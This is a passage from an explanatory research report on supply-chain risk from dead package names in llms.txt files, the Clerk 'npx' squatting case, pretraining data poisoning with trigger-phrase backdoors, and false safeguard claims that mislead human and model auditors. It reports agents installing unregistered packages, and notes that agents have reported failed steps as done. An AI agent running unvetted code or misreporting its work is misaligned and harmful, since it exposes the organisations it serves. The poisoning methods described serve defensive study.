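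Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 dead references, which would lower the share of affected files to 1.4%. One of the two file totals is probably a misprint. The article may report 237 references rather than 227 because it counts packages and domains instead of commands.

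The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that did nothing except report back when installed. The first report arrived within four minutes and a second within the hour, according to *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. Both came from networks that Hertz identified as belonging to Fortune 500 companies. A few dozen more reports followed, from other large companies and from startups. Hertz did not name the companies because they were still correcting their documentation.

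Each package also recorded the chain of programs that led to its installation. These chains included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research. Heaton takes this to mean that agents were behind the installations in general, but the report that Schneier quotes says only that agents "were involved". None of the three AI companies had responded to requests for comment when that report appeared.

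The experiment is good evidence that agents inside companies install packages from strangers, but weaker evidence that they found the package names in llms.txt files. A chain of programs identifies the agent that ran the command, but not where the agent got it. The agent could have taken it from the vendor's ordinary manual or a README, or produced it from memory.

The same team filled part of this gap with a laboratory test of five setups with leading models and two command-line agents. 三村 reports that even when the task mentioned only the vendor's name, agents sometimes looked up the official documentation on their own and installed an unregistered package named in it. The test confirms that documentation can lead agents to install such packages, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

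The quick first response also calls for some caution, because it could have come from a company's own security scanner. A control package like Lanyado's would help show how many of the few dozen responses came from such scanners.

Hertz contrasts the problem with prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Here the vendor may have written a legitimate command that becomes dangerous later, when the vendor abandons the package or domain and somebody else claims it. A filter for hostile text would not flag the command, because its wording does not change.

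Planted instructions seem to be much rarer than dead names. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 files and found four genuine prompt injections, all apparently jokes or demonstrations by technically skilled people. The search relied on known phrases, so it will have missed some, and its sample was very different from Hertz's. Still, four in 584,107 is a far lower rate than Hertz's 120 in about eight thousand.

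### The Clerk command

One of the names that Hertz's team investigated already belonged to somebody else. It came from the documentation of Clerk, a company that provides sign-in services for web applications. Clerk has a plugin that searches an application's code for pages and functions that lack a check that the user has signed in. The plugin includes a tool called the Bulk Fixer, which adds the missing checks. In early July 2026, the manual gave this command for running it:

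`npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

The command ran a real security tool, though it looks like a model's invention because no package of that name existed at the time. Clerk distributed the tool inside a package with a different name, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, and the manual's setup instructions began with installing that package. The short command therefore worked for anyone who had followed those instructions. For anyone else, npx looked in the registry for a package named after the command.

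Eriksen found the same confusion between command and package names, and it is just as easy to miss in testing. The writer of the instructions almost certainly had the plugin installed, so an agent that goes straight to the Bulk Fixer section, or starts with a fresh copy of the project, is more likely than the writer to reach the registry.

Someone registered the name that summer, and on July 24 OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, recorded the package. It contained no working tool. When installed, it sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. Amazon's scanner, one of the entry's two sources, classed it as a probe for gathering information. The entry doesn't identify who was behind the package or say how many victims there were. The motive is also uncertain, because security testers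 sometimes use similar probes to prove that a weakness exists.

Anyone who installed that package to protect their application got no protection from it. A developer would probably notice, since the real Bulk Fixer edits the code and lists anything it could not fix. An agent might also notice, or it might report the job as done, as agents have done with other failed steps. There is no evidence that this happened with Clerk's tool.

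三村 reports that Clerk corrected the manual after hearing of the problem. The command is now `npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, and Clerk explains that the added part "ensures the command always runs from" its own package.

Neither version of the manual identifies its author, so it is unknown whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. The mistake was in the command for running the safeguard, but the manual's description of the safeguard was accurate and even cautious. Clerk warns that the plugin only examines code and "doesn't enforce anything at runtime", that it doesn't check what a signed-in user is allowed to do, and that it can't follow protections from one file to another.

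### Where the dead names come from

Nobody has established how many of the 227 commands a model wrote. The react-codeshift case showed that models do write commands for packages that don't exist, but one case can't show how common this is. Tom's Hardware lists several ordinary reasons a package might be missing. It may have been removed, moved or not yet released, or the writer may have mistyped its name. A company might also write its instructions before release and then choose a different name for the package. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds copying errors and hallucinated documentation as possible causes, but gives no counts.

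Common Crawl's July 2026 collection gives indirect evidence about how people produce llms.txt files. About 68% of the files followed a template, and most of these came from website builders and plugins that create the file automatically. Wix, one of these builders, accounted for 41% of the collection. The templates mostly list a site's existing pages or direct agents to a service run by the builder. A program that copies a manual into an llms.txt file can repeat a dead package name but doesn't invent one.

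Another 1.43% of the files, about 8,350, had traces of a chatbot. The most common trace was an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". In 287 files, somebody had pasted text from ChatGPT with its citation markers still in it. Such traces remain only when people don't read what they publish, so the real share of AI-written files must be higher, by an unknown amount. The share may also differ among the large companies in Hertz's sample, which are less likely to use a website builder.

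Whether a model invented a package name or a vendor abandoned it makes no difference to the agent that installs the package, but it does affect the remedy. Looking up names before publication would catch most of the invented ones, but not a name that the vendor abandons two years later. Someone has to keep checking for those as long as the documentation stays online.

### How often anyone reads an llms.txt file

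Dead names in llms.txt files may matter little if hardly anyone reads the files, and several studies suggest that most have no readers. The largest study, by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, covered 137,210 domains. According to Common Crawl's summary, 28% of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files were never requested. *llms.txt, Explained* says only that 97% received no requests in May 2026, so some of those files may have been requested in other months.

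A smaller study by the marketing company Semrush found no visits from four well-known AI crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, in two months of one website's logs. Google has said that its search engine doesn't need llms.txt. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), Google's search specialist John Mueller compared the file to the keywords tag, an old way of describing a page to search engines, which stopped using it long ago. Yet in May 2026 Google added a check for llms.txt to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites, and this will probably lead more sites to publish one.

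Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file range from under 0.005% of all websites (Sistrix) to 28% (Ahrefs), depending almost entirely on which sites a study includes. In Common Crawl's sample of sites its crawler could reach, 11.7% of requests for the file returned text. The file is especially common among companies whose services other programs use. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) requested it from such companies' websites on November 1, and 7,588 of the 26,886 that answered (28%) had one.

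Only 2,485 of those sites had a security.txt, a file that gives an address for reporting security problems. Anyone who finds a dead installation command on one of the others will have to look harder for someone to report it to.

The low readership is compatible with the results of Hertz's experiment. The typical llms.txt file belongs to a small site built with Wix, or to one of the 2.5% of addresses in Common Crawl's collection that were for sale, and no coding agent has a reason to open it. Agents do have a reason to open software documentation, which specification.website describes as the heaviest use of the format. More than 1,100 files in Ahrefs' data did receive requests (3% of 28% of 137,210), and the documentation of popular programming tools is probably well represented among them.

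The Semrush result is even less informative about coding agents, because the crawlers Semrush looked for mostly gather pages in bulk for search engines and model training, whereas a coding agent fetches a page when its current task calls for it. A name that points to nothing can do harm with a single reader if that reader can run commands without approval. webhosting.today adds that the llms.txt proposal has no rules on who may write the file and no way for an agent to check that it is genuine.

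### Repositories and web domains

Documentation can point to missing websites as well as missing packages. The dead references in Hertz's sample included expired web domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify, which anyone could claim. These addresses may be harder to clean up than package names. PyPI or npm can remove a malicious package for everyone at once, but many separate companies sell domains and host websites, and each handles complaints in its own way.

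Models also invent addresses when they haven't read any documentation. Spira and colleagues found this with GitHub repositories (the "HalluSquatting" research), and Li and Gao found it with web domains. An invented address is harder to correct than a dead link in a manual. Clerk could correct its command in one place, but nobody can do that for an address that a model produces in thousands of separate conversations. Accurate documentation still helps, because an agent that reads the correct address in a project's manual doesn't need to guess. The owners of new projects have the most to gain from publishing it, since the models that Spira and colleagues tested usually got recent addresses wrong.

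### A crawler block that does not exist

Almost everything above concerns packages and addresses, not safeguards in the narrow sense. Common Crawl also found some nonexistent safeguards when it checked what llms.txt files claimed about its crawler, CCBot. In 32 files, site owners had written that CCBot was not allowed. CCBot follows robots.txt, not llms.txt, so on August 17, 2026, Common Crawl checked the robots.txt files of those sites.

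It could check 31 of them, and none blocked CCBot. Fifteen sites placed no restrictions on it, eleven closed off only a few sections, such as a jobs page, and the other five allowed it by name.

The clearest case is proform.com's llms.txt file, which has a section on the status of the site's robots.txt "as of June 2026" that lists CCBot as blocked. The actual robots.txt doesn't mention CCBot and allows all crawlers. Common Crawl attributes the mismatch to the description and the real file drifting apart, so the block may once have existed. It may also never have existed, and there is no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the section.

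About 6.6% of the files in the collection contain rules, such as limits on how fast a crawler may request pages, although the format doesn't support them. The opposite mistake was even more common, with sites returning their robots.txt at more than 136,000 of the addresses where Common Crawl requested an llms.txt or llms-full.txt file.

A false notice about CCBot produces no error that would alert the site's owner. The crawler collects the pages as usual, and they go into an archive that many AI developers use to train models.

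## Whether false documentation enters training data and returns in later models

A false sentence in a manual could reach a later model through Common Crawl's archive or a similar collection. Someone has to publish the sentence, a crawler has to copy the page, and the page has to pass the filters that developers use to choose training text. The model then has to learn the claim well enough to repeat it. If people publish text in which the new model repeats the claim, it could enter training data again.

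Researchers have measured the steps separately, but nobody seems to have followed one false instruction from AI-generated documentation into training data and then into a later model's output. The evidence comes from planted text, invented package names and false claims about other subjects, not from invented safeguards.

### From a web page to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a web page puts it into training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

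P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

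A company's manual doesn't depend on a comment box, so its chances rest mainly on the crawler and the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested several sets of filters on output from Poison Fountain, an anti-AI service that feeds crawlers faulty technical text and code. The researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68%, such as programming interfaces that don't exist and false statements of fact. They then ran the text through the filters behind three well-known training collections, with these shares passing:

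| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the three filters removed most of the faulty text, but they also removed nearly all the genuine documentation. None of the filters removed a page because its content was wrong. Most removals of Poison Fountain text, for example, came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which pages full of numbers and symbols fail.

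Code passes filters much more easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code contained errors both before and after filtering. A code comment describing a nonexistent protection would probably pass the filters with the code around it.

Text published online does not always enter Common Crawl's archive. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified eight public addresses that people had described as serving text meant to poison or trap crawlers, and Common Crawl had saved such text from three of them. Poison Fountain's feed accounted for only 14 documents in six monthly crawls. Of the other addresses, one blocked AI crawlers and another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so the crawler saved them without their content.

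Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, so a fluent false sentence is more likely to survive than obvious nonsense. Filtering may also become less common. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models will eventually do better on unfiltered web text, but this could take up to about 10^30 training calculations, so most developers will probably keep filtering for now.

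### How few documents can change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of documents in a large training set can be enough to plant one kind of behaviour in a model. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

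Models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 of the documents, but not when trained on 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour.

This is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because a trigger phrase is unusually easy to learn. The phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other document contradicts what follows it, and the researchers tested the models by entering that exact phrase. By contrast, someone asking how a product limits failed logins uses common words that the model has seen in many accurate manuals. The product's real documentation may also contradict the false page. If the false page is the only one about a product, the product's name could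 work a little like a trigger.

Graf and colleagues tried planting opinions without a trigger by training models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the lowest dose of these comments raised this share from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the increase shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

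That dose was about 520,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while the 250 documents in the trigger study contained about 420,000. The trigger study's documents reliably taught a triggered behaviour, but a similar amount of text barely changed an ordinary preference in the finished assistant. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measured different things.

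Models can learn false facts if they see them often enough. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports training eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several facts, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models then preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The models also answered yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, where a fixed rule used their answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements.

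A model can also answer direct questions about a fact correctly but rely on the false version when making a choice. In a test of the smallest model with 500 false statements per fact, 63 choices switched from the true capital to the false one, including 26 involving facts the model still got right on direct questions. Asking a model whether a product has a login limit may therefore not reveal whether it would rely on one when writing a configuration file.

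Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 arsonists over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, the model claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one after neutral text and three after corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. Similarly, a model might repeat a false claim that a product limits failed logins without naming the invented setting.

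Correcting the text may not undo all the damage. When false statements had replaced the true ones, later training on the truth restored the models' direct answers but left their accuracy in the game at 10.8%, slightly below chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same training. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, as when a bad tutorial exists alongside a real manual, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

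### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Accidental errors can enter models too, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, where digitisation joined "vegetative" from one column of text to "electron" from the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

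Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source, although OpenAI and many other developers don't disclose enough to confirm this.

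The case is good evidence that models can pick up an accidental error and that it can persist through several generations of models. It is less certain that models then put the error back into papers. The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s and had appeared in 22 by April 2025, which fits with authors using AI to write, but they could also have copied it from one another.

A false safeguard would be much harder to trace than these three words. They have almost no reason to appear together, so nearly every appearance comes from the error, whereas a model could describe a login limit without having read the false page. The test also used text from the papers where the error began, which made the models far more likely to produce the phrase than an ordinary question would.

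An expert can also recognise the phrase as nonsense by reading it, but has to test a product to find out whether a plausible safeguard exists. Even with such a distinctive phrase, the error is hard to remove from training data, because a filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles explaining the mistake.

### Invented names that several models share

All five of Churilov's models invented 104 package names in common. The models might have learned these names from the same false pages, which would be evidence for the loop, but Churilov suggests two other explanations that don't require a false page.

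One explanation is that the models learned from the same informal writing. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and every company's crawlers collect many of the same posts. A model may then put the nickname in an installation command.

The other explanation is that models apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Code for Ember, a toolkit for building web applications, correctly imports "@ember/service", which looks like an npm package name. But Ember supplies that module inside its main package, so there is no package by that name to install. A model that has learned how npm packages are usually named could write the faulty install command without having seen it.

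Both explanations predict that different companies' models will invent the same names, so finding the same names can't show which is right. Comparing pairs of models doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented (34%), by far the largest overlap. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared under 18%, almost the smallest. If shared training text were the main cause, two models from one company would probably share more names than that, although their later training may have made the names they invent less similar.

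Searching training text for invented package names gives better evidence. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched large public text collections for names that eight models had invented. It found 38% of the names from OLMo (28 of 73) and 72% of those from Llama-3-70B (21 of 29). Only OLMo's training data was public, so the search for the other models' names used collections they might have learned from.

The researchers then examined the sources of five names per model and found several innocent explanations. A name might belong to another file in the same project, to one part of a real package, or to a package that its maintainers had since retired. Some names, such as "win32com", are real modules in packages with different names. In such cases the source text was correct. Either the model had taken the name out of context or the test had counted a valid import as an invention.

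A model may also invent a setting's name without having seen it in any source. Kalai and colleagues show that models would produce errors even if all their training text were true, and expect more errors when some of it is false. A model's use of an invented setting is therefore not evidence that anyone had published it before.

### What happens when models train on model output

There is a broader dispute about how AI-written text, already a sizeable share of the web, affects the models that train on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on such text causes irreversible defects, an effect known as model collapse. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which models lose rare information and a late stage in which their output becomes narrow and no longer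 resembles the original data.

The outcome depends on what happens to the older data. Let D₁ be the original text, and let Sₙ be the text that model n writes after training on Dₙ. In the "replace" set-up, each new model trains only on the previous model's output:

Dₙ₊₁ = Sₙ

In the "accumulate" set-up, the new text joins everything collected before:

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ Sₙ = D₁ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

If every batch is the same size, the original text makes up a tenth of the tenth model's training data when each new batch is added to the earlier ones, and none of it when each new batch replaces them.

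Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tried both with small language models trained on children's stories. Under replacement, the models' error on test text grew with each generation. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even D₁ was AI-written.)

They also explained the difference mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + … without limit. Under accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, so the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

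Those results are two years old, and later work has not settled the dispute. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research on both sides, including an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible.

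Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error keeps growing with each generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it to mean that a model does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off but stays high has collapsed only by the second definition.

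Recent work also accounts for the fact that developers select their data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds, in a statistical model, that accumulation helps only if the selection step keeps the information that matters. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that obtains verified answers to machine-written questions before using them for training. This method checks whether the content is correct, which the web filters described above do not do.

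But all these studies measure overall quality, which is a poor way to detect one rare false claim. On MMLU, a widely used test with 14,042 questions, learning one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.007 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false capitals and another, in the same way, on true ones. The first scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU, a difference that could easily be chance. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a medical study by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests didn't change.

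Accumulation protects average quality by keeping all the data, but this could also help a false claim survive, because a false page in S₁ is still there when the tenth model trains. Collapse could remove the few accurate pages about a little-known product, since rare information disappears early, and a model trained without them would have to guess what protections the product has.

### An experiment that would test the loop

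Researchers could test the loop directly with a method from Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*. They take a model whose developers saved copies of it during training, change selected documents in the next batch of training text, and retrain from the earlier copy. Any difference from the original model, beyond the normal variation between runs, comes from the changed documents. For false safeguards, the experiment could work like this:

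1. Choose several hundred real but little-known products and invent a protection for each. Search the training text to make sure that it doesn't already mention these protections.
2. Write a manual page for each product. At random, give some products a page with the false claim and others a matching page without it, and vary the number of copies from one to several hundred.
3. Put the pages through ordinary filters, train on those that pass, and then carry out the usual instruction tuning.
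4. Ask how to get the protection without naming the invented setting, and have the model write a configuration file. Check the answers for the false claim as well as the setting's name.
5. Have the model write new manuals for the same products, add them to the next model's training text, and repeat.

The products with accurate pages are needed for comparison, because models invent settings even without false pages. The difference between the two groups is the effect of the false pages. In the last step, the loop would sustain itself only if each false page led, on average, to at least one new false page that passed the filters. Otherwise the claim would gradually disappear.

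The cost should be manageable, at least for small models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran many separate experiments while training a single model, and the invented protections could likewise be tested in a single run. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) shows why the search in step 1 matters. It studied what a model learns from one inserted document and was meant to compare a true story with a fabricated one. But the training text already contained four passages about the subject of the true story, so the study ended up comparing a familiar story with a new one.

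Tracing a false answer to its source is harder. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that identified the faulty examples behind a model's errors almost perfectly, but it searched only 1,000 examples, 100 of them faulty. A full training set contains billions of documents.

An easier check could use the invented command "npx react-codeshift", which began to spread in October 2025. Researchers could ask open models trained on data from before and after that date to update old React code, and count how often each one suggests the command. Since a model can apparently make up the name without having seen it, they would need to show that the newer models suggest it more often, and then rule out other differences between the older and newer models as the cause.

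## How written safeguards give deployers, reviewers and auditors false confidence

A false description of a safeguard does harm when somebody acts on it. Suppose a manual says that a server blocks an address after five failed logins, but the server has no such limit. A deployer who trusts the manual may decide against two-factor sign-in. A reviewer who sees the limit mentioned in a pull request may not look for it in the code. An auditor may quote the manual as evidence that the limit exists, and the customer who reads the audit report then has a second document with the same false claim.

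A missing login limit and the false belief that it exists do separate harm. In a hypothetical example, a server with no login limit has a 10% chance of a break-in each year, and two-factor sign-in would cut that to 2%. A deployer who knows the limit is missing adds two-factor sign-in, while one who trusts the manual does not, so the manual's false claim raises the risk by 8 percentage points. The claim adds no risk for a deployer who would never have used two-factor sign-in, although that server still has a 10% chance of a break-in because the limit is missing.

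Measuring this extra harm would take an experiment in which some deployers read a false claim and others read a true one or none. Nobody seems to have run one with people, though a close equivalent used language models as the auditors. The experiments with people measure a related effect, their confidence in insecure code or in security rules that a model wrote.

### Programmers who used an AI assistant

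The first controlled evidence that an AI assistant can make code less secure and its users more confident came from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, which appeared at a security conference in 2023. They gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Chance decided who got an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The 33 people with the assistant and the 14 without it could all search the web. These are the shares whose answers had no security mistakes:

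| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People who used the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers combined all the tasks and controlled for experience, the effect on security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

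The text and the results table also give different figures for the share of people without the assistant who wrote code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input run commands on the database. The figure is 7% in the text and 21% in the table. The table is probably right, because only its figure fits the reported share of working answers. If so, the gap between 21% and the 36% among the assistant's users could easily be due to chance.

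After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. On every task, those with the assistant gave higher ratings on average. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so the direction of this difference is more informative than its size.

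The sessions show how this confidence could arise. For the signing task, the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant copied such an answer, fixed a missing import, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when the tests passed. None of these steps required the participant to open the documentation and see the warning. Another participant said of an encryption key, "I'll trust my AI for now".

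A newer experiment found a similar tendency but no statistically significant effect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional programmers each do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox.

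Copilot made the programs much more likely to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot wrote a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the programs in either group was fully secure, even though participants knew the researchers would judge security. All 44 programs for the encrypted connection failed to check that the certificate matched the server's name. Without that check, a program can set up an encrypted connection with an impostor, and the user sees nothing wrong.

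Participants disagreed that they had solved the task securely in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. This points the same way as the earlier result, but the difference could be chance. These counts also leave out people who gave a neutral answer, some of whom probably had doubts. Because every program was insecure, the experiment could not show whether Copilot makes fully secure programs rarer. Particular mistakes were about as common in both groups.

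Earlier experiments also disagreed. According to Mousavi and colleagues' summary, one with 58 students found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs, while one with 25 students and professionals found that Copilot improved security on the more complex problems. The models in all these experiments are now old (Copilot was running GPT-4o), so the error rates are weak evidence about current assistants, though users' habits may have changed less.

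Only two of the 44 users raised security with Copilot in their own words. One of them requested a security review, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and left the task without following it. The researchers later added a request for a review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the program might use an outdated form of encryption, and 42% of the missing name checks. For some of the uncorrected name checks, it stated that the check was "not implemented here". A user who asked would often have learned that the protection was missing.

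Experience may not help much. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which used interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that years of experience did not reliably predict how well they handled security while using AI.

Data from real projects suggest that a person's involvement matters more. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, a security scanner found newly introduced flaws in "vibe-coded" changes at about 3.8 times the rate for changes written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate for changes written by people and agents together. Joint work therefore introduced detectable flaws at only about 1.2 times the human rate. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, which could explain some of the gap. The scanner also can't measure what the developers believed about their code.

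A model's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) examines how well models' confidence matches the security of the code they write. It describes models producing vulnerable code with high confidence, and warns that people are less likely to review such code carefully.

### Experts judging intrusion-detection rules

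An intrusion-detection system is a safeguard that compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert when something matches. Each rule includes a message explaining the alert to the analyst. If a rule can't match the attack it names, the system raises no alert when that attack happens, and the analyst sees the same thing as if there had been no attack.

Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked security specialists whether they would trust such rules if a model had written them. They contacted 137 people, but their main results come from ten, including security researchers, engineers and professors. Four had at least three years' experience with intrusion detection, and another four had about one. The rules came from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the study team had already removed those with obvious inventions or bad explanations.

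Each participant saw four rules, each with a description of the network it was meant to protect and that network's known weaknesses. They said whether the rule was good enough to adopt there and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. They approved the rule in 15 of 40 judgments (37.5%), with an average confidence of 3. When the researchers asked whether they would put a rule into use exactly as written, more than 70% of the answers were no.

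One of the rejected rules described a nonexistent safeguard. According to its message, it detected repeated attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, but a participant noticed that it examined SMB traffic, which computers use to share files. The rule was valid and would have loaded without an error. Anyone reading the list of messages would have thought the network was protected against SSH password guessing.

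The study can't show whether the experts trusted the right rules, because it used their own verdicts to measure correctness. Those verdicts sometimes conflicted. For example, one participant thought that a rule used its detection filter correctly, but another doubted that the rule's tracking would work. Running the rules against recorded attacks would settle such disagreements, and one participant suggested adding a tool for this.

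Approval rose from 30% for the rule in the simplest network to 60% in the last scenario, while average confidence fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Di Filippo and colleagues think participants struggled to examine rules closely when there was more to read. That would be worrying, since real networks are larger than any in the test. But each scenario had a different rule, so approval may have been higher in the last one because its rule was better.

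The four most experienced participants approved 5 of their 16 rules (31%), so the other six approved 10 of 24 (42%). The researchers conclude that expertise is critical, but with only ten participants, a gap this small could easily arise by chance.

The participants, all specialists, were generally wary of the system. On average, they rated their trust in a version that would put rules into use by itself at 2.0 out of 5, and the need to keep a person involved at 4.3. They had also agreed to spend their time looking for faults, whereas an analyst who must approve dozens of rules before the end of a shift may look less closely. One participant was concerned that such a system might gradually change how reviewers approach detection.

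### Automated auditors that accept good news

Companies increasingly have language models review code for security flaws, often with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes may warn that a check is missing or state that one is present. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models treat these two kinds of note alike. They controlled which claims were true, so their experiment is the closest available to a direct test of false safeguard claims.

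The researchers used pairs of real C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed. A model read a function and some notes, then had to call the function vulnerable or safe. Some notes were true. Others were either false guarantees, which said that a flawed function had the check it lacked, or false alarms, which said that a fixed function still lacked the check. A careful reader could have disproved either kind from the code. The researchers ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

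False guarantees made the model deepseek-chat miss more flaws. It found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they contained false guarantees about the same operations. False alarms about a missing check instead raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, since a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note pushed the verdict towards its own claim:

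G = P("safe" with false guarantees) − P("safe" with true notes), on flawed functions

L = P("vulnerable" with false alarms) − P("vulnerable" with true notes), on fixed functions

asymmetry = G − L

If deepseek-chat gave a verdict every time, then roughly G = 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and L = 0.21 − 0.33 = −0.12, which gives an asymmetry of 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

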